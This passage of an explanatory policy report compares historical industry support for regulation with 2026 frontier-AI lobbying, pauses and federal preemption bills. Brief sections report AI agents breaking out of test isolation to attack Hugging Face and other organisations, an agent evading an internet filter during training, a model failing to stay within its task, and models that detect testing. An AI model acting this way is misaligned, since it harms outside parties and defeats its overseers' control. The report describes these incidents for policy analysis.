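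To test the theory, Kennard identified listed American companies that had both lobbied on the bill and publicly supported it. The bill was likely to make coal-fired electricity more expensive, so Kennard measured how many of each company's competitors were in places that relied heavily on coal. Companies whose competitors were one standard deviation more exposed than average were about 70 percent more likely to lobby for the bill. A company's own exposure made no statistically significant difference. A second measure, based on where coal reserves lie, gave similar results.

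These are correlations, and location is only a rough guide to a company's costs. Kennard started with 8,216 companies, but missing data reduced the two main samples to 531 and 2,724. Some companies may also have supported the bill to obtain free permits or other favours for their industry, though the results held when Kennard accounted for several such provisions. The study is still more informative than a set of chosen cases because it includes companies that opposed the bill or ignored it. Kennard estimates that at least about 35 percent of the companies lobbying on the bill wanted it to pass, and about a third of these were electric utilities.

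Companies do not always know in advance whether a rule will help them. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that it could comply easily, while competitors with old gas plants could not. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard.

### Why the bill's supporters lost

The House passed the bill in June 2009, but it died in the Senate the following year. Companies had spent about $700 million lobbying on it, according to *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. That was around 14 percent of all recorded lobbying at the time.

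Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated what the lobbying money had achieved. They judged whether the bill would help or hurt a company by its share price rather than by its own statements. As Gabbatiss (2019) explains in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, they compared share prices with the odds in a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law. If the odds improved by 10 percentage points and a company's shares rose by 0.2 percent more than they otherwise would have, investors apparently expected the bill's passage to add 2 percent to the company's value.

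By this measure, General Electric and the Californian utility PG&E stood to gain, and they spent $53.7 million and $49.7 million on lobbying. FedEx and Boeing stood to lose and spent $35.8 million and $27.7 million. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* notes that the firms that stood to gain spent more in total, but lobbying by those that stood to lose had more effect. Meng and Rode used a model of how firms compete for influence to calculate that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent. An earlier estimate had put the worldwide cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion, so the 13-point drop amounts to an expected cost of about $60 billion.

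Nobody can observe what the bill's chances would have been without lobbying, so the 13 points depend heavily on the model. Even without lobbying, the bill had a 45 percent chance of failing in the model. The finding that opponents were more effective is probably more reliable than the 13-point estimate. Meng and Rode suggest that opponents may have been better at organising, gathering information or lobbying on related issues, but their data cannot show which mattered. The Senate's rules may also have helped them, because 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) cites Gao and Huang's finding that members of Congress who receive large contributions from carbon-emitting firms are more likely to vote against climate measures, though those firms may simply give to politicians who already agree with them.

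Duke Energy belonged to the coalition behind the bill, yet Meng and Rode list it among the companies that stood to lose. Investors may have misjudged how the bill would affect Duke, or Duke may have preferred a law it had helped shape over whatever might come instead. When the bill failed, President Obama turned to the EPA's existing powers to regulate pollution.

Maxwell and Briscoe concluded from the CFC case that governments should look for companies that would profit from an environmental rule and encourage coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The climate bill had a well-funded coalition of this kind but still failed. Meng and Rode recommend giving opponents more free permits to weaken their resistance. But in Kennard's model, making compliance cheaper for the weaker firm can lead to less regulation, because its competitor then has less reason to lobby for the rule. Giving each company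 a fixed number of free permits might avoid this problem, because a company that burns more coal would still use up permits it could have sold, so its competitor would keep its advantage.

### Six conditions

Taken together, the studies and the earlier cases suggest six conditions that make an industry more likely to ask for a rule:

- **The careless option is closed.** A law, a large customer or a loss of buyers stops the supporter from going back to its old practices.
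- **Compliance is feasible, and cheaper for supporters.** They can meet the standard in the time allowed, at a lower cost than their rivals.
- **The rule can reach the rivals that matter**, including foreign and small ones.
- **Someone can check compliance.**
- **A worse rule is credible.** It might be harsher, or it might differ from state to state.
- **A few large firms can speak for the trade.**

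In the table, "partly" means that a condition held for some firms, markets or products, and "disputed" means that the evidence conflicts or experts disagree. "Feasible only" means that supporters could comply but had no clear cost advantage.

| Case | Position of the trade | Careless option closed | Feasible and cheaper | Reaches rivals | Can be checked | Worse rule credible | Large firms speak for trade |
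|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1986 | Asked | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign bribery, 1997 | Asked | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Meat, 1906 | Asked, but fought the terms | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toys, 2007 | Asked | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical plant security, 2005 | Asked | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
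| Fresh produce, 2007 | Asked | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Car exhaust, 1965 | Asked | Partly | Feasible only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemicals in products, 2009–16 | Asked | Partly | Feasible only | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Tobacco, 2000 | Split | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptocurrency, 2022 | Split | No | Disputed | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Climate bill, 2009 | Split | No | Yes, for some | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
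| Car safety, 1966 | Fought until defeat was near | No | Feasible only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Methyl bromide, 1992–2005 | Fought | No | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Makers only |

In all eight cases where an industry asked for a rule, its leading firms could comply in the time allowed, the rule applied to at least some important rivals, somebody could check at least part of what firms did, and a few large firms could speak for the rest. The carmakers that fought rules in 1966 also met all these conditions, so the conditions seem to make support possible without giving firms a reason to offer it.

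Whether the careless option was still open comes closest to separating the two groups. It was at least partly closed in all eight cases where a trade asked for rules, and open in the five where the trade split or fought them. Some individual firms, including Philip Morris and the backers of the climate bill, asked while it was open, but they had other things to gain, such as a better reputation or an advantage over competitors. How far the option had closed also varied widely. DuPont had lost only its aerosol market when it changed its position.

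Other conditions are not necessary. Carmakers asked for federal exhaust standards although none expected to comply more cheaply than its rivals. American exporters asked for a treaty against bribery although they faced no threat of a harsher law and secret payments are hard to detect. A credible threat of a harsher law also does not guarantee support. The strawberry growers faced a deadline in American law and got it postponed. A threat seems more likely to produce support when an industry believes it cannot defeat or delay the threatened rule, as the exporters had learned during the 1980s.

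Thirteen chosen cases cannot establish that any of these conditions caused the support. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never appear in the cases. The conditions also overlap. California's exhaust law, for example, both kept carmakers from neglecting exhaust controls in one state and made a patchwork of state rules more likely. The cases are not independent either, because chemical companies appear in several of them and nearly all the firms are American. Knowing that an industry gave way also makes it easier to find a credible threat in the record.

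The statistical studies avoid some of these problems but are narrower. Kennard's study and Meng and Rode's both compare many companies, but on only one bill, while Perlman's covers many decisions about one kind of product. A better test would start with a list of industries that had faced a scandal or a strict bill, and only then look up what each had asked for.

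## What AI developers have asked for, and what restraint has cost them

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have asked for rules on such companies since 2023. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Congress did not create the agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified in favour of regulation that July.

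In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and hire an auditor. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

A year later Anthropic backed a milder California bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require their models to pass any test. Anthropic also supported similar bills in New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first opposed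 SB 53 but later pushed to toughen it.

### A promise withdrawn, and two plans for testing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary code for handling dangerous capabilities. It used to include a promise to pause if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped the promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

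In June, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal regulation eight days apart. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal and found that it specified preemption of state law far more fully than how models would be measured, what thresholds would apply, or which bodies would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to supply much of the missing detail.

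Anthropic published its framework alongside an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared governments to a wise but very slow tree. He now thought that transparency laws were not enough, because Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much a frontier model could disrupt cybersecurity. The framework would cover developers that used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. As The Decoder explains, these companies would have to:

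- publish a safety framework, and a risk report at least every six months
- report serious security incidents within 15 days
- hire at least one independent evaluator
- let qualified outsiders test their models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research.

A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The government soon shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without any such law. The White House did this through export controls on a Friday in June, citing a way around Fable's safeguards. The AI blogger Zvi writes in *AI #173* that officials had first called Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to act. The models were still offline a week later. The halt does not count as voluntary restraint because Anthropic did not choose it.

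### Pauses after agents attacked real targets

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

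OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. METR's report independently confirms the attack, but the details of the pauses come from the companies.

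### The requests of September

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc lists what the company wanted imposed on itself and its competitors:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity
- clear rules for reporting incidents
- monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intended
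- prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls
- an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before release.

OpenAI also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and protecting children who use chatbots. Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states would build a national baseline that Congress could later adopt.

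Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for slower progress as well as better testing. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
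2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other developers. Amodei wrote that the second step needed government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He said coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported giving evaluators access, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

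OpenAI soon had to stop work again. On 20 September one of its agents got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By 25 September the company had said it would pause other training and evaluation in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests.

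On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei later wrote that the accord also called for steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so it is a voluntary code.

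### A leaked bill

By late October Anthropic was defending a leaked draft bill that it had shared with Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have preempted so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the draft among reasons to doubt Anthropic. He thought it contained good provisions but seemed meant to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems and to set a very high bar for federal officials to do so. His list also included the February change to Anthropic's scaling policy and a letter in which the company told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from that letter. Amodei replied with a list of the company's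 sacrifices, among them supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepted that these were substantial but thought circumstances had forced several of them.

### Two statements on 30 November

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours afterwards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* goes through Amodei's clauses one by one, and they are much more specific than OpenAI's:

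| Subject | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | Federal law for frontier developers only | Shared standards, with no mention of legislation |
| Risk assessment | Whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally | Not mentioned |
| Testing | By government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | Developers must demonstrate safeguards, but to whom is left open |
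| Outside evaluators | Access like an employee's | Not mentioned |
| AI that builds AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | No specific rule |
| Capability limits | An agency sets thresholds, and safety must keep up before a company may pass them | Limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which can loosen over time |

The waiting period is Amodei's answer to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. A company that had trained a much more capable model could use it for safety work during the wait, but not to develop the next frontier model. He gives no values for the capability thresholds.

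OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Companies' scores would be comparable only if they tested on the same text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI has begun publishing its own perplexity results, which it considers commercially sensitive.

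Both companies were concerned that other developers might be less careful. Altman and Brockman wrote that they were making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. They wanted progress to continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". Amodei thought self-regulation was inadequate because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

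He also wanted federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. The position on state law is hard to reconcile with the draft bill Anthropic had shown Congress weeks before. Either the company changed its mind after the leak, or its lobbyists had been asking for something its chief executive would not defend in public.

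Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Some members of Congress want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### Weeks lost and models released

Anthropic's longest delay was over Mythos. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a programmer's sceptical blog, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". METR tested an early version in March, so the model existed months before June, but the test can't show why Anthropic waited or how long its lead would have lasted.

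OpenAI's August pause had little visible effect on its releases, since the company began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The September pause probably hurt OpenAI more. Altman and Brockman say it came "at a real competitive cost" but give no figure. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article Freedom Bunker reposted from another site. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

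OpenAI shelved a version of Astra that was due in October, but it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new Astra. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Fable on one broad index of capability and was three points behind on another. OpenAI evidently lost some weeks of sales but did not fall far behind, although nobody outside the company can say how good its models would have been without the pause.

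In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, from November to January. The company took the extra time, at least six weeks, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

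Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check either date. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have brought legal trouble. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow the company down and reduce its revenue. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless.

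Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The law Amodei wants would make it four to six times as long. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 48 days after Claude Opus 5.5, so if a 60-day wait had applied from Opus's release, the company still couldn't have used Opus for frontier research when Fable came out. The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice, especially since researchers can keep using the previous model.

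Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm such delays. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has committed to doing the same. But Zvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Companies that want fewer rules

Three days after Amodei's September essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Google signed the White House accord but kept releasing models through the autumn. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman presenting to his staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts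 that he will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

Nvidia, which sells AI chips, also signed the accord. It has opposed tighter limits on selling its chips to China, while Amodei wants Congress to strengthen those limits along with the rules on developers. Zvi writes that OpenAI has stopped supporting such limits.

Smaller companies have their own complaints. The American Innovators Network argued in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* that a pause on state laws would spare developers and consumers confusing and contradictory rules. In July 2025, the Senate defeated an attempt to block state laws without replacing them with a federal law, which Amodei had publicly opposed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected big technology companies to keep pressing for freedom from state rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video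 company, objected to Amodei's November plan because he thought it would let the leading developers write the rules and shut others out.

Some of the people and companies asking for rules have also funded election campaigns on either side of the debate over AI regulation. Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November statement, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were early backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to fight strict AI regulation. Meta set up its own committees that year to support friendly candidates in state elections. In February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

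## Which of the historical conditions hold for AI

Rated on the same scale as the thirteen earlier cases, frontier AI in December 2026 is a divided trade that fully meets only one of the six conditions:

| Condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Careless option closed | Partly |
| Compliance feasible, and cheaper for supporters | Disputed |
| Rule reaches the rivals that matter | Partly |
| Someone can check compliance | Partly |
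| A worse rule is credible | Yes |
| A few large firms can speak for the trade | No |

Several of these ratings depend on which rule is being considered. Any large developer can publish a safety plan and let an auditor read it, but it is much less clear how a developer would show that it complied with a limit on what its models can do.

### Promises a company can rewrite

A company's request that its competitors face the same rules is more believable if the company can't drop its own precautions, and AI developers mostly can. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and no law stopped it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2025), leaves safety standards largely to the developers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies by publishing a "barebones framework" written in general terms.

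Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that sells in Europe can't abandon safety work altogether. Lawsuits could also make carelessness expensive, but American law on AI liability is unsettled. A 2025 Senate bill proposed to classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue over harm those systems cause, which suggests its sponsors did not think existing law was enough.

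Customers and investors have put little pressure on developers. No fall in sales comparable to the toy industry's in 2007 seems to have followed this summer's attacks by AI agents. Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares less than four months after the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

The White House did more to make a careless release risky when it forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime and notes that the company got no due process. Developers now have to consider that the government may take a flawed model off the market, but they can't know in advance which flaws will lead it to act. That gives them reason both to be careful and to want a more predictable law.

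Some companies may also restrain themselves out of conviction. Anthropic and OpenAI gave something up when they paused work, but each decided when to stop and when to resume, as DuPont did under its 1975 pledge.

### Small firms and the charge of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for state rules that he said were hurting startups. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has also accused the leading companies of seeking capture. The charge is plausible because fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a small firm's budget, as they did for toy workshops. A $10 million yearly audit would take a third of the budget of a startup that spends $30 million a year.

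Supporters of regulation reply that the proposed laws don't apply to small companies. The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It has three tiers, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
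| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Let a licensed verifier assess its precautions continuously |

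A startup with $30 million a year would almost certainly never train a model large enough to qualify. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies" and leaving the rest alone.

If anything, the thresholds may exempt too many developers. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise them but not lower them, although developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If the computing needed fell by half each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a new model with the same capability would fall outside the Act. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would fall outside the two upper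 tiers, because they cover only companies that pass both the revenue and the spending threshold. Anthropic's framework would cover such a laboratory, since heavy spending on research is enough.

Thresholds only partly address the charge of regulatory capture. Many small firms build on openly released models and would suffer if a law led developers to stop releasing them. Business customers might also start to insist on audited suppliers. And if every leading developer had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, as Amodei proposes, their ranking would probably stay the same. Philip Morris's rivals worried that FDA regulation would have a similar effect.

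Other critics make almost the opposite accusation, that Anthropic is seeking a law too weak to constrain it. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft leaked in October read like business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could block a model only to prevent an imminent disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion.

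However, the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for its emergency powers. The larger difference is in who could suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a suspension, initially for 45 days, and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and no other federal agency could have suspended it.

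Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a more generous assessment from Bullock, who thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places, such as auditors' access to information. Bullock added that someone who took safety seriously might still want weaker shutdown powers if they feared a president who disliked a particular AI company. Anthropic had good reason to fear this, because it had lost two models to a government order four months earlier.

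The draft therefore fits an insurance motive better than the motive Sacks alleges. It exempts startups, which a company trying to burden them would not do, and it has a judge approve each order, which a company worried about arbitrary orders might well want. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

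### Rivals abroad and models anyone can copy

Congress can bind every American developer, whereas the chemical industry's code and the toy makers' association could not bind every company in their industries. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so on paper it would also apply to a Chinese company with American customers. But it would be hard to collect a fine of up to $1 million a day from a company with no American assets. American bribery prosecutors had the same trouble with foreign firms that had no American connection.

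Openly released models are even harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run a copy. The Commerce Department could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that openly released models were about four months behind the frontier. If American developers had to wait 90 days before building on each new model, that lead would shrink to about one month, assuming the developers of open models kept up their pace. Those developers could also slow down, because they learn from the leaders. But an American company that wants parity still has reason to worry about a rule that doesn't bind its foreign competitors.

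The US government may have more control over Chinese developers through chips than through fines. A developer that can't get enough chips will find it harder to train a frontier model, whatever law it is under. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None of these had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, a powerful chip it had won permission to sell there. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

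These controls could widen the gap between American and Chinese developers, which would put companies that follow strict American rules at less of a disadvantage. But the controls only slow Chinese developers down and do not require them to be careful, whereas the bribery treaty obliged other governments to forbid what American law forbade.

### A test for lead and a test for danger

Any competent laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint, and the result holds until the paint changes. An AI model's test results depend on the instructions, tools and time the testers give it, so two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model. Further training can change the model after the test, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

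The FRONTIER Act sets no numerical limit comparable to the one for lead. Licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $2 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is $500 million, so the model passes. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $2.5 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance of something that has never happened.

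Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom and supports the bill, agrees that AI "is hard to measure". He thinks this is a reason to have competing verifiers who can update their methods, rather than fixed rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a December panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair demand here, although Schruers represents technology companies and asking for definitions can be a way to delay a rule.

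Checking a company's conduct is easier. An auditor can determine whether a developer followed its published plan, protected its weights from theft and reported an incident on time. An evaluator with access to the company's internal work could check whether it had waited 60 days before using a model for research. Such a rule resembles meat inspection, in which officials watched the work as well as the product.

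Meat inspectors, however, worked for the government, while most AI auditors would work for companies paid by the developers. Bullock expects this to cause a race to the bottom under Illinois's law, with auditors competing to give their customers the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, objects that the market for verifiers will take years to set up, while the bill as introduced would block state laws immediately.

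### Three similar state laws and a new Congress

Companies that want federal preemption often cite the number of state bills. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In Semafor's *Debatable*, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, said roughly 1,200 proposals and laws made compliance virtually impossible for startups.

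Frontier developers face less of a patchwork than these totals suggest. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) notes that many state bills concern subjects such as deepfakes, workplace surveillance and data privacy. By July 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Bullock describes the three laws' transparency rules as substantially identical, so a developer can use much the same documents in each state, although Illinois also requires outside audits. In the carmaker example, a state that copied its neighbour's rule added only a third as much cost as one that wrote its own. The three laws put their main duties on large developers, so startups have little reason to object to them.

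The companies have more reason to fear what states will do next. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues. The Trump administration has held some states back so far. In February it told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over the original.

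Meanwhile, attempts to displace state laws have become narrower:

| Date | Measure | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Would displace laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years |
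| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties on developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one |

The November revision is floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and lets states go further, so companies would still face much of the patchwork they complain about. It could also lead to disputes over whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. For example, a state might require incident reports sooner than the federal law but in less detail. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

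The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared the June draft with the Clean Air Act because federal and state officials would enforce the draft together. The comparison fits enforcement but not preemption, since the Clean Air Act allows California's stricter exhaust standards, while the draft would have suspended the states' frontier AI laws altogether.

A company that backs a federal floor is probably not doing so mainly to escape state laws, so its reaction to Trahan's revision should help show its motives. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although Amodei has since endorsed a floor. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended narrow preemption by pointing to federal law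 on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The nuclear comparison works against the draft because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can itself order a reactor to shut down, whereas the Commerce Department would have had to go to a judge.

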